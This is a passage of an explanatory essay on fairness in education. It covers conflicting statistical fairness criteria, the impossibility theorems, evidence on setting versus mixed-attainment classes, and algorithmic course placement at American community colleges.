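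Grades also became harder to compare between schools, because differences in schools' optimism affected them again. David Simmonds, another MP on the committee, described a teacher who had been told that a subject with one A* the year before could have only one in 2020. Ofqual replied that its guidance contained no such rule. But if the formula had also held back a strong pupil at that school, the reversal did not help her, because both her calculated grade and her teacher's grade reflected the school's record.

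The gaps between social groups changed less than the grades did. Nearly all the final grades were the teachers' own, so the gaps were close to those in the middle column of the table above, wider than in 2019 at A and A* and narrower at B and C. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), which reproduces a summary of Ofqual's research, suggests that the formula would have kept closer to the patterns of earlier years. Stratton and colleagues still found that most of those patterns changed little. Apart from earlier results, the pupil and school characteristics they studied explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A-level grades.

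Nobody can know whether Nadia would have got an A* in the exam. As Noden and colleagues point out, the same is true of every pupil whose two grades differed.

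## Statistical definitions of fair selection and why they conflict

Roger Taylor defended England's 2020 grades by comparing groups of pupils and schools. Statisticians have turned such comparisons into exact definitions of fairness. Most of these definitions are for decisions like the one about Ruth's advanced class, where a school selects pupils by using a score to predict who will pass. An example with two groups shows how the definitions work and why they conflict.

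Suppose that groups A and B have 100 pupils each, but A has more high scorers. In both groups, 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers would pass the advanced course.

| Group | High scorers | Of these, would pass | Low scorers | Of these, would pass | Would pass in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 75 | 15 | 35 |

If the school admits all the high scorers, 80 per cent of the pupils admitted from each group pass. But the school admits 40 of A's 50 capable pupils (80 per cent) and only 20 of B's 35 (57 per cent), so a capable pupil is much less likely to get in if she belongs to B.

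The school could close this gap by also admitting some of B's low scorers at random. To admit 80 per cent of B's capable pupils, it needs 28, which is 8 more than it has. Only one low scorer in five would pass, so it has to admit 40 to find 8 who would. It then takes 65 pupils from B, of whom 28 (43 per cent) pass and 37 fail.

### Definitions from the theory of testing

Between 1966 and 1976, test theorists worked out most of the definitions now in use, as Hutchinson and Mitchell show in their history. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had made discrimination by schools and employers illegal, and people wanted to know whether tests discriminated.

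Under Anne Cleary's 1968 definition, a test is biased with respect to a group if it consistently predicts course marks that are too high or too low for the group's members. The predictions come from the line that best predicts course marks from test scores across all pupils. For example, if the line predicts a course mark of 56 for anyone with a test score of 58, but recent arrivals who score 58 average 63, the test is biased against recent arrivals. Cleary checked the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, class photographs and a list kept by a civil rights organisation. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

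The two-group example meets Cleary's standard, since high scorers in A and B have the same chance of passing. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that this wasn't enough, because fairness depends on how a school uses the scores. He wanted each group to get places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. If A gets 50 places for its 50 capable pupils, B should get 35 places for its 35, not 25. The school would need a lower threshold for B.

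In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that capable members of every group should have the same chance of selection, which computer scientists now call equal opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year but did not recommend it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added a condition about the pupils who would fail. Their condition and Cole's together are now called equalised odds.

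Below, *a* is the group, Y = 1 means the pupil would pass, and D = 1 means the school admits her. P(X | Z) is the share of pupils with Z who also have X. Each definition of fairness requires its expression to have the same value in every group.

| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | Early version |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given predicted probability *r*, *a*), which must also equal *r* | Close to Cleary, 1968 |
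| Proportional selection | P(D = 1 given *a*) ÷ P(Y = 1 given *a*) | Thorndike, 1971 |
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given *a*) | Close to one of Darlington's, 1971 |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, *a*) | Cole, 1973 |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, *a*) | Linn, 1973 |
| Equalised odds | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, *a*) and P(D = 1 given Y = 0, *a*) | Petersen and Novick, 1976 |

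Predictive parity and equal opportunity are easy to confuse because both relate admission to passing. Predictive parity compares groups by the share of admitted pupils who pass, while equal opportunity compares them by the share of pupils who would pass that are admitted. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) associates predictive parity with the decision-maker, who knows only the score, and equal opportunity with the people the decision affects. A school can check predictive parity from its own records, but to check equal opportunity it has to estimate how many of the pupils it turned away would have passed.

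Each criterion would apply to the example as follows. If a rule selects only some of the pupils with a given score, a lottery determines which ones.

| Rule | Admitted, A / B | Pass, of those admitted | Admitted, of those who would pass | Admitted, of those who would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers (predictive parity) | 50 / 25 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 57% | 20% / 8% |
| Proportional selection | 50 / 35 | 80% / 63% | 80% / 63% | 20% / 20% |
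| Demographic parity | 50 / 50 | 80% / 50% | 80% / 71% | 20% / 38% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 / 65 | 80% / 43% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 57% |
| Equalised odds | 38 / 31 | 80% / 68% | 61% / 61% | 15% / 15% |

Petersen and Novick rejected equalised odds partly because they thought it required equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would pass. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this was a mistake, and the last row shows a rule that satisfies equalised odds with base rates of 50 and 35 per cent. But that rule turns away 12 of A's high scorers, about 10 of whom would have passed, and admits 6 extra pupils from B, only about one of whom would pass.

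### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington compared several of these ideas in 1971 by expressing them as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose group and course results have a correlation of 0.2, so one group does slightly better, and test scores and course results have a correlation of 0.5. Each definition then permits a different correlation between group and test scores.

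| Idea | Permitted correlation of group and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with the same score have the same expected result (Cleary) | (group, result) ÷ (test, result) | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | (group, result) | 0.2 |
| Pupils with the same result have the same expected score | (group, result) × (test, result) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Scores are unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

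(The translations are exact only if the data follow bell-shaped distributions.)

So a test that is fair by Cleary's definition may show a correlation between group and score four times as strong as the third definition allows. The gap widens as the test predicts results less accurately. If the test's correlation with results were 0.25, the correlation between group and score could be 0.8 under Cleary's definition but only 0.05 under the third. This is because Cleary's definition requires differences in score to account for the whole difference in results between the groups, and a weak predictor can do that only if the groups' scores are far apart. If the test's correlation with results were 0.1, the formula would give 2. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so no test that weak could be fair by Cleary's definition.

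Thorndike's figure lies between Cleary's and the third. Darlington considered it as a compromise but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts results perfectly or group and results are uncorrelated. Computer scientists found much the same two exceptions 45 years later.

### The impossibility theorems

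Researchers returned to the question because of a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that people rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

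Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both sides could be right. She proved that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups, as they did in the data, where 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Her proof takes only a few lines, and it works just as well for the school. Call the base rate *p*. Let PPV be the share of admitted pupils who pass, FNR the share of capable pupils whom the school turns away, and FPR the share of pupils who would fail but get in. As shares of the whole group, the admitted pupils who pass are p(1 − FNR), and the admitted pupils who fail are (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of failures to passes among admitted pupils is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

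(1 − p)FPR ÷ p(1 − FNR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When the school admits all the high scorers, A's figures are 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2, and B's are 0.35/0.65 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.57 = 0.08. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* isn't, the right-hand side differs, so FPR has to differ too. One exception is a rule so cautious that every pupil it admits passes, because (1 − PPV)/PPV is then zero in both groups. (A rule that admitted only pupils who would fail would also escape, but no school wants one.)

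The formula does allow a school to equalise any two of the three. For instance, if the school chose 36 of A's 50 high scorers by lottery, 80 per cent of admitted pupils in each group would pass, and the school would admit 57 per cent of capable pupils in each. This would satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity. But it would be levelling down, because 14 high scorers in A would lose their places and nobody in B would gain one.

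Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about predicted probabilities, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, of the people given a predicted probability *v*, a share *v* actually have the outcome (calibration).
- The people who will have the outcome get the same average prediction in each group.
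- The people who won't have the outcome get the same average prediction in each group.

The theorem is that a method of assigning predictions can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Perfect prediction means that everyone with the same recorded features has the same outcome.

The example shows why. Let *y* be the average prediction for pupils who would pass and *x* the average for those who would fail, and suppose that both are the same in A and B. If predictions are calibrated, they add up to the number who would pass in each group:

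A: 50x + 50y = 50

B: 65x + 35y = 35

The first equation gives *x* = 1 − *y*. Substituting this into the second gives *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every pupil who would pass must have a prediction of 100 per cent and every pupil who would fail a prediction of 0. In the example, where every prediction is either 80 or 20 per cent, pupils who would pass have an average prediction of 68 per cent in A and 54 per cent in B. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many other values of *x* and *y* would solve them.

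Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. The easy way to meet them is to predict the base rate for everyone, which doesn't help a school that has to choose. The theorem applies to a teacher who writes down a percentage for each pupil as much as it does to a computer.

Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that, when groups have different base rates, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration, and is compatible with equalised odds only if the score is useless for predicting the outcome.

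### Does approximate fairness avoid the conflict?

The criteria generally still conflict when a school needs its percentages to match only roughly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that predictions can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The closer predictions come to meeting the conditions, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base rates to equal.

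In practice, approximately equal error rates may be good enough. Suppose a better test lets the school admit 80 per cent of capable pupils in both groups, and 80 per cent of admitted pupils pass. With base rates of 50 and 35 per cent, Chouldechova's formula implies that the school admits 20 and 11 per cent of the pupils who would fail. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent, these error rates would be 20 and 16 per cent. If the base rates stayed at 50 and 35 per cent but the school admitted 95 per cent of capable pupils and 95 per cent of admitted pupils passed, the error rates would be only 5 and 3 per cent. Many people would accept a gap of two percentage points, so a school with a very good test or very similar groups may have no significant conflict between the definitions.

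But the conflict is worst where people are most worried about fairness, because the groups differ a lot and the test is mediocre.

Another approach is to weaken one of the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, introduce a criterion called Spanning, which follows from calibration and keeps some of its interesting properties, but is compatible with equalised odds in some non-trivial cases. However, predictions can satisfy Spanning without being calibrated, so a school that adopted it would have no guarantee that 80 per cent of pupils given an 80 per cent chance of passing would pass.

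### Comparing individuals instead of groups

All of these criteria, like Taylor's defence of the 2020 grades, compare groups and can miss unfairness to a single pupil. *Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires treating similar individuals similarly. Robert Guion had suggested a similar idea for employment in 1966, when he wrote that people who are equally likely to succeed on the job should be equally likely to be hired.

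As Kizilcec and Lee (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, the difficulty is deciding who is similar. Price would compare Ruth with the fluent readers who also scored 58, while Lowe would compare her with the fluent readers who are equally good at mathematics, who probably scored higher. Guion's version needs each pupil's probability of success, which nobody can observe. A school would have to estimate it with a model, perhaps the same one whose fairness is in question.

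*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision about a pupil would have been the same if she had belonged to a different group. Lawyers and parents often think about discrimination in this way, but it is hard to say what else would have been different. If Ruth had grown up in the country, she would read English faster, and she might also have had different mathematics teachers. We can't settle this with data on groups, scores and outcomes, because different causal accounts can fit the same figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a deeper objection about traits such as sex. If part of being a boy in a certain society is that people steer you towards mathematics, we can't imagine a girl as a boy and assume her interest in mathematics would stay the same.

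### Which criteria does fairness require?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects to the common description of the theorems as a trade-off between kinds of fairness, because it assumes that both sides of the trade-off matter. If fairness doesn't require equal error rates, a school's error rates can differ between groups without making its selection unfair.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this with an imaginary case. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, gives that number as the probability of heads, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair.

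In Room A, 12 people each have a coin labelled 0.75 and 8 have one labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have a coin labelled 0.6 and 10 have one labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the other figures differ.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of those predicted heads, share who get heads | 75% | 60% |
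| Of those who get heads, share wrongly predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Of those who get tails, share wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |

Hedden tests eleven criteria in this way, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration. It does so because Room B is full of people whose coins are nearly even, and any method will make more mistakes about them. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

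This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of an unfair prediction. It is less helpful for judging a real school, because the labels on the coins are correct by definition, unlike test scores. Hedden accepts that the case is unrealistic and that race and sex, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and influence how people behave. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply in which she, Eleonora Viganò and others argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

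Another reply comes from the philosopher David Gray Grant, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He notes that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, even when they would do well, which makes it harder for them to show their ability. In the two-group example, the score is calibrated, yet 43 per cent of B's capable pupils have low scores, compared with 20 per cent of A's. If that is because B's pupils had worse teaching, they seem to have a complaint that calibration does not capture.

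Legal scholar Deborah Hellman would put less weight on calibration than Hedden does. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity and similar measures are about what to believe, while fairness is usually about how to act. If a high score goes with the same chance of passing in both groups, a teacher can interpret it the same way for either group, but still has to decide how bad it is to turn away a capable pupil compared with admitting one who fails.

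Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the two errors. When the school admits all high scorers, it wrongly admits 10 pupils from A and wrongly turns away 10. From B it wrongly admits 5 and wrongly turns away 15. The ratios differ because B has fewer high scorers. The school used the same threshold for everyone, so the difference doesn't show that it worries more about failures when the pupils come from B. For this reason, Hellman treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, such as biased data or an earlier injustice that the algorithm makes worse, and not as unfairness in itself. This seems about right, and it gives the school something to investigate. She adds that more accurate predictions would reduce the problem.

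People value calibration, the one criterion Hedden keeps, because it seems to make a score mean the same thing whoever gets it. But Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that 25 of B's 75 low scorers are recent arrivals like Ruth, and that 10 of them would pass, compared with 5 of the other 50. The prediction of 20 per cent is correct for B's low scorers as a whole, but 40 per cent of the recent arrivals would pass and only 10 per cent of the others. It isn't clear, then, whether Ruth's score means a 20 or a 40 per cent chance of passing.

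A school could also calibrate its predictions for recent arrivals, but then somebody could ask about recent arrivals who are girls, or who have good mathematics teachers. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. The philosopher Benjamin Eva suggests checking only socially significant groups. This would make the task manageable, but people would have to agree on which groups to include, and Ruth might not be in any of them.

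Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that explains some of this disagreement. They argue that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different prospects to people who differ in traits such as race but are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes. Price thinks the mark a pupil earned justifies giving her a place, so on his view pupils with equal marks should have equal prospects, which a single cutoff achieves. If Lowe thinks being able to pass the course justifies a place, she should want capable pupils to have equal prospects whatever their group, which is Cole's criterion. The principle doesn't settle which of them is right about what justifies a place.

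### Why the test theorists stopped

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness in March 1976. Research on statistical definitions then nearly stopped. By that time, theorists had more than a dozen definitions, knew that some conflicted, and had found no statistical reason to prefer one over the others. Thorndike had written in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judgements about the fair use of a test. Linn wrote in 1976 that people needed to openly discuss the values contained in the definitions.

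Petersen and Novick thought that equalising figures between groups could approve the discrimination it was supposed to correct. They wanted selectors to state how much each possible result is worth and then choose the rule with the highest expected total. Suppose the school counts each pass as a gain of 1 and each failure as a loss of 1. A low scorer from B has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so admitting her is worthwhile only if the school values a pass by a pupil from B at more than 4. This method makes the value judgement explicit, which the formulas above don't, but someone still has to justify the figure of 4. Darlington had made a similar proposal in 1971, using a number to represent the value placed on selecting members of a particular group.

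Many researchers turned to checking individual questions for bias, where the test-maker at least controls the score used for comparison. But group adjustments became common outside academic journals. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to report job applicants' test results as rankings within their own ethnic group. The practice was hotly debated by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

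In 2001, Cole called the results of the research "ultimately disappointing". She wrote that it had produced no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness, and that the measurement profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

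## Sorting pupils into classes and courses

Definitions of fair selection can be used to judge who gets into the advanced class, but not whether there should be one. Ruth's school could abolish the class and teach pupils of all levels together, and then nobody would need to predict whether she would cope in it. Whether that would be fairer depends partly on how it would affect Ruth, Tom and the pupils now in the advanced class.

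### How schools group pupils

*Setting* groups pupils by attainment in one subject, so a pupil can be in the top set for mathematics and a lower one for French. *Streaming* groups pupils by a judgement of their general ability and keeps them in the same class for every subject. Americans call similar arrangements *tracking*, a word they also use for sorting students into easier and harder courses. A *mixed-attainment* class has about the same range of attainment as the whole year group.

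*The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) asked heads of mathematics at 98 English secondary schools how they group 11-year-olds. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for research on teaching, funded the work. Schools could give more than one answer about how they assigned pupils to sets. Of the 68 schools that used setting, 60 relied on national tests from the end of primary school, 43 on a test of their own and 20 on teachers' judgements. Most had three or four levels of set, though one had nine. Of the 30 mixed-attainment schools, 12 assigned pupils to classes at random, and 12 taught their very lowest attainers separately in a small "nurture group".

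A set can differ from the one above it in its teachers, pace, curriculum and classmates. In her 1985 critique of American tracking, Jeannie Oakes argued that higher tracks tended to get better lessons. If she was right, schools that track pupils give the best teaching to those who are already ahead. Hodgen and colleagues cite English research that found lower sets tended to get less qualified teachers and a narrower curriculum. Their own survey is more reassuring about teachers. Of the 68 schools that used setting, 43 said they rotated teachers between levels, 13 said they tended to give subject experts the lower sets, and 6 said the higher sets. But these are the schools' own accounts, and rotating teachers doesn't make the lessons equal. The researchers saw top sets move faster and spend more time on exam content. The Education Endowment Foundation also warns that taking high attainers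 out of a class can slow the progress of the pupils who remain.

A wrong placement does less harm if the pupil can easily move, but the longer two sets study different things, the more a pupil has to catch up on when she changes. *Moving sets during school year 'rarely' leads to better attainment* (Tes, 2026) reports research from the National Institute of Teaching that found no link between changing sets mid-year and better results. This could be because pupils who move struggle with unfamiliar topics, or because it makes little difference which set they are in. Placement matters more as exams approach, because the lower tier of England's mathematics GCSE doesn't offer the top grades. In *Strengthening Secondary Maths*, written for the national centre that supports mathematics teaching, Trubridge (2026) warns that early decisions about tiers carry significant risk if they cut pupils off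 from the full curriculum.

### Comparing schools that set with schools that mix

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that pupils in higher sets gained more than pupils in lower ones. This shows that the gap between the sets widened, but not that pupils in the lower sets would have learned more in a mixed class. To find that out, researchers have to compare schools that use sets with similar schools that don't.

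Ideally, researchers would assign schools at random to setting or mixed-attainment classes. Hodgen and colleagues had tried something like this in a small pilot, but some schools went back to setting in the second year. So for the new study they found schools that already used mixed classes in mathematics and matched them with setting schools that had similar intakes. They recruited 28 mixed-attainment and 69 setting schools, and followed pupils from age 11 to 13, between September 2022 and July 2024. The final analysis covered 14,877 pupils at 27 mixed-attainment and 62 setting schools. It adjusted for each pupil's earlier test score and family circumstances, and for features of the school.

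The effects below are in standard deviations. A negative number means pupils in mixed-attainment schools did worse than similar pupils in schools that used setting. An effect of −0.14 would move an average pupil down about six places in a group of 100.

| Pupils | Effect of mixed classes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Lowest third on earlier tests | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
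| Middle third | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Highest third | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Only the effect on high attainers is statistically significant, since all the other intervals include zero. The headline was nevertheless that pupils in mixed classes made "one month's less progress". The foundation converts effects into months and rounds them, so an effect of −0.05 became a month less and one of 0.04 became no difference.

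Low attainers' confidence in mathematics was 0.19 standard deviations lower in mixed-attainment schools, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.10. The researchers had expected it to be higher in mixed classes, where nobody has put these pupils in the bottom set. The analysis includes only about half of the low attainers, so the exact figure is doubtful. But one head of mathematics at a mixed-attainment school had noticed the same pattern, and thought that weaker pupils lost confidence as they repeatedly watched others succeed.

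Lesson observations suggest why high attainers made less progress in mixed classes. These classes moved at about the pace of a bottom set. Teachers gave extra challenges to pupils who finished early, but the challenges often had little to do with the lesson, and the researchers never saw a class discuss them. In Tes' *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out* (2026), Becky Taylor, who co-led the study, recalls that only two of 47 lessons included any meaningful work in small groups. She also points out that high attainers' scores still improved in mixed classes, but by less than those of similar pupils in sets.

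### Objections to the study

The study has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. About 30 per cent of the pupils dropped out or had no usable result. Only a tenth of the schools using setting that the team approached agreed to take part. The team estimated that only 120 to 190 schools in England taught mathematics in mixed classes to both year groups, so these schools may be unusual in ways nobody measured. The foundation rates the security of the main finding as low to moderate.

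Yarker (2026), in *Stretch and challenge?*, doubts that the two groups of schools were similar enough to compare. Inspectors had judged that 15 per cent of the mixed-attainment schools required improvement, compared with 3 per cent of the setting schools. This is a fair worry, because weaker teaching in a few schools could account for some of the difference. The analysis adjusted for inspection grades, but a grade is a crude measure of how well a school teaches mathematics. However, weaker teaching doesn't easily explain why high attainers lost ground while low attainers didn't.

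Marks (2026) argues in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?* that the nurture groups make the study like a medical trial in which 40 per cent of the hospitals offering one treatment switch their sickest patients to the other. These groups do make the result for low attainers harder to interpret, but they take only the very weakest pupils, while the study's low attainers are a third of the year. Her main argument is that both kinds of school taught in much the same way, with the teacher at the front and everyone doing the same tasks, so the study can't show what mixed classes would achieve if teachers gave up the idea of fixed ability.

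She is right about that, but most head teachers have the narrower question of what will happen if they mix their classes and keep roughly the same teachers and lessons. The study is reasonably good evidence on that, at least for 11- to 13-year-olds learning mathematics. It is less useful to a school prepared to retrain its whole department.

Kirby (2026), in *Rendered invisible*, argues that attainment data do not capture how setting affects children. She spent time in a class of five- and six-year-olds whose mathematics groups were called rectangle, square, triangle and circle, and the children quickly worked out which was the top group. She describes stress, fragile self-worth and fear of questions with no correct answer. The confidence results are evidence against part of her account, since low attainers seem to have been less confident in mixed classes. But a seven-item questionnaire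 would probably miss a lot of what she saw, and five-year-olds may react differently from twelve-year-olds.

Jeremy Hodgen, the study's other leader, told Tes that he hoped schools wouldn't "change things overnight". The Education Endowment Foundation's *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment* recommends that teachers of mixed-attainment classes challenge their high attainers, and that schools with sets don't reserve their specialist teachers for the top sets.

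### Why the evidence varies

Older research was less favourable to setting. The Research School Network reports that the foundation's 2021 summary of 58 studies found no overall effect, but high attainers gained a month's progress and low attainers lost three. Much of that research is old and comes from the United States, where pupils in different tracks may study different courses. In England all pupils are entitled to the same mathematics curriculum, which may limit the harm.

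Some experiments have found that grouping pupils by test score helps both weaker and stronger pupils. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, describe a 2011 study of 121 Kenyan primary schools by the economists Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer. Some schools split pupils into two classes by test score, and the others split them at random. Scores rose more in the schools that grouped by score, in both the lower and the higher class. The economists attributed this to teachers being able to match lessons to the level of the class, whereas teachers of mixed classes had reasons to aim lessons at the strongest pupils.

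In the English lessons, teachers of mixed classes seem to have done the opposite and pitched them low. This would explain why separate classes helped low attainers in Kenya but not in England. If so, the effect of mixing depends a good deal on which pupils the teacher aims the lesson at. Even in England, though, more than a third of low-attaining 12- and 13-year-olds say lessons move on before they have understood the topic, according to Tes' *Fear of growing knowledge gaps in secondary maths* (2026).

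### Is a narrower gap fairer?

In the 2026 study, the gap between high and low attainers was 0.18 standard deviations smaller in the mixed-attainment schools. About three quarters of that difference came from high attainers progressing less, and the rest came from a gain for low attainers that may not be real.

Someone who cares only about equality of attainment should prefer the mixed classes, since the gap is smaller. But this comes close to levelling down. An egalitarian could reply that education is partly positional, meaning that its value to one person depends partly on how much others have. That might matter at 18, but it is a poor reason for making a twelve-year-old's mathematics lessons too easy. An egalitarian who cares about social background, as Coleman did, learns even less from the study. The effect on poorer pupils was 0.01, compared with −0.05 for all pupils, and such a small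 difference could easily be due to chance.

A prioritarian looks first at the low attainers. Taking the estimates at face value, and treating the three thirds as equal in size, each low attainer gains 0.044 from mixing, while each middle attainer loses 0.043 and each high attainer loses 0.137. Mixing therefore has a net benefit only if a gain for a low attainer counts more than about four times as much as the same gain for anyone else ((0.043 + 0.137) ÷ 0.044 = 4.1). Some prioritarians would accept that weight. But the data are also consistent with no gain for low attainers, in which case no weight would be enough to offset the losses. The lower confidence of low attainers in mixed classes also counts against mixing. On this evidence, priority for the worst off gives little support to mixed classes, but strong support to finding something that would help low attainers.

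Merit seems to provide the clearest case for sets. Price would say that high attainers have earned faster lessons and that mixed classes deny them these. But if a school sorts pupils at 11 and gives the top set a head start on exam content, the results at 16 will partly reflect the sorting. To justify sets on merit, a school therefore has to place pupils accurately and give them real chances to move up. If Ruth can't move into the top set next year, she has a complaint under Price's own principle.

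### Who gets tested for the gifted class

Placement can also go wrong before anyone takes a test. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied mainly on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. The district then began screening every second grader, at about age seven, without changing the standard for admission. Many more poor, Black and Hispanic children got places. They could have met the standard before, but nobody had nominated them.

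Suppose 50 rich and 50 poor children in a district would qualify, but adults refer only 40 of the rich children and 15 of the poor ones for testing. Even if the test is perfectly accurate for all 55, the result will be lopsided. An analyst looking for bias in the scores would find none, because the other 45 children have no scores. Screening everyone fixes this without lowering the standard, so both merit and equality are reasons to do it.

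Bergman and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Card and Giuliano, in which placing gifted students in advanced work did not change their test scores. Other studies found that it led more students to take advanced courses later and go to college. Card and Giuliano also studied a district that assigned pupils to classrooms by test score, and found large gains for Black and Hispanic pupils. *Have schools abandoned 'gifted' children?* (Korbey, 2026) reports growing calls in England to bring back a national gifted programme. Its designers would have to decide who nominates children and what those children will learn.

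### Letting an algorithm place students

Tracking is common at American community colleges, which offer two-year courses and admit almost anyone who has finished high school. Most give new students a short multiple-choice test. Those who score below a cutoff have to take a remedial course, which costs tuition but doesn't count towards a degree. Bergman and colleagues tested an alternative with 12,526 students at seven colleges in New York State.

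For each college and subject, they took records of past students and fitted an equation that predicts the chance of getting a C or better in the first college-level course. It combined the placement test score with high-school grades and, where available, facts such as how long ago the student left school. It did not use race or sex. A simple invented version would be:

chance = −0.15 + 0.2 × average school grade + 0.002 × test score

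Maya has an average grade of 3.2 out of 4 and scores 40 on the test, so her predicted chance is −0.15 + 0.64 + 0.08 = 57 per cent. Leo has an average of 2.0 and scores 80, which gives −0.15 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 41 per cent. A college that used the test alone, with a cutoff of 60, would send Maya to the remedial course and Leo to the college-level one. A college that used the equation, with a cutoff of 45 per cent, would do the reverse.

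The colleges chose the cut points themselves. The researchers gave them spreadsheets showing how many students each possible cut point would place in the college-level course and how many of those would pass. In one hypothetical example for English, the test places 40 per cent of students in the college-level course, and 60 per cent of them pass. A cut point of 45 per cent would place 75 per cent of students there, and 60 per cent of them would still pass. The pass rate is higher than the cut point because 45 per cent is the lowest predicted chance of passing among the students admitted. The colleges generally chose to keep pass rates the same and admit more students. They could instead have used the better predictions to admit the same number and have fewer of them fail.

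The researchers then randomly assigned each new student to placement by the test or by the algorithm, without telling students or teachers which.

| Effect of the algorithm | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students it placed differently from the test | 23% | 55% |
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
| Took that course in the first term | +2.6 points | +14 points |
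| Passed it in the first term | +1.9 points | +7 points |

Students passed 63 per cent of the college credits they attempted under the algorithm and 64 per cent under the test, so letting more students into college courses hardly changed the pass rate. The algorithm's effect was biggest in English, where test scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed.

### Fairer than the test

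The algorithm raised college-level placement for nearly every group the researchers examined. In English, Black students gained more than white students, and in mathematics, women gained more than men. Pass rates within each group stayed about the same as under the test, but this does not establish predictive parity, which compares the groups with each other. Hispanic students became more likely to get into college-level mathematics, but white students gained more, so the gap between the two groups widened. A strict egalitarian would regret the wider gap, while a prioritarian would probably welcome the result because Hispanic students were better off than under the test.

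Comparing placement rates doesn't show whether either method turns away capable students from one group more often than from another, and a college normally can't see how the students it turns away would have done. But at one of the seven colleges, almost every student would have got into the college-level course under at least one of the two methods. Because the method was chosen at random, the researchers could see how nearly all kinds of student did in that course.

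They compared students from different groups who would do equally well in the course. In mathematics, the test was about 15 percentage points less likely to place a Black student in the college-level course than an equally successful white student. With the algorithm, this gap was 6 or 7 points. The algorithm also reduced the gap for Hispanic students from about 14 points to about 2, and for women compared with men from 13 to 2. In English, the gap for Black students was 21 points with the test and almost zero with the algorithm.

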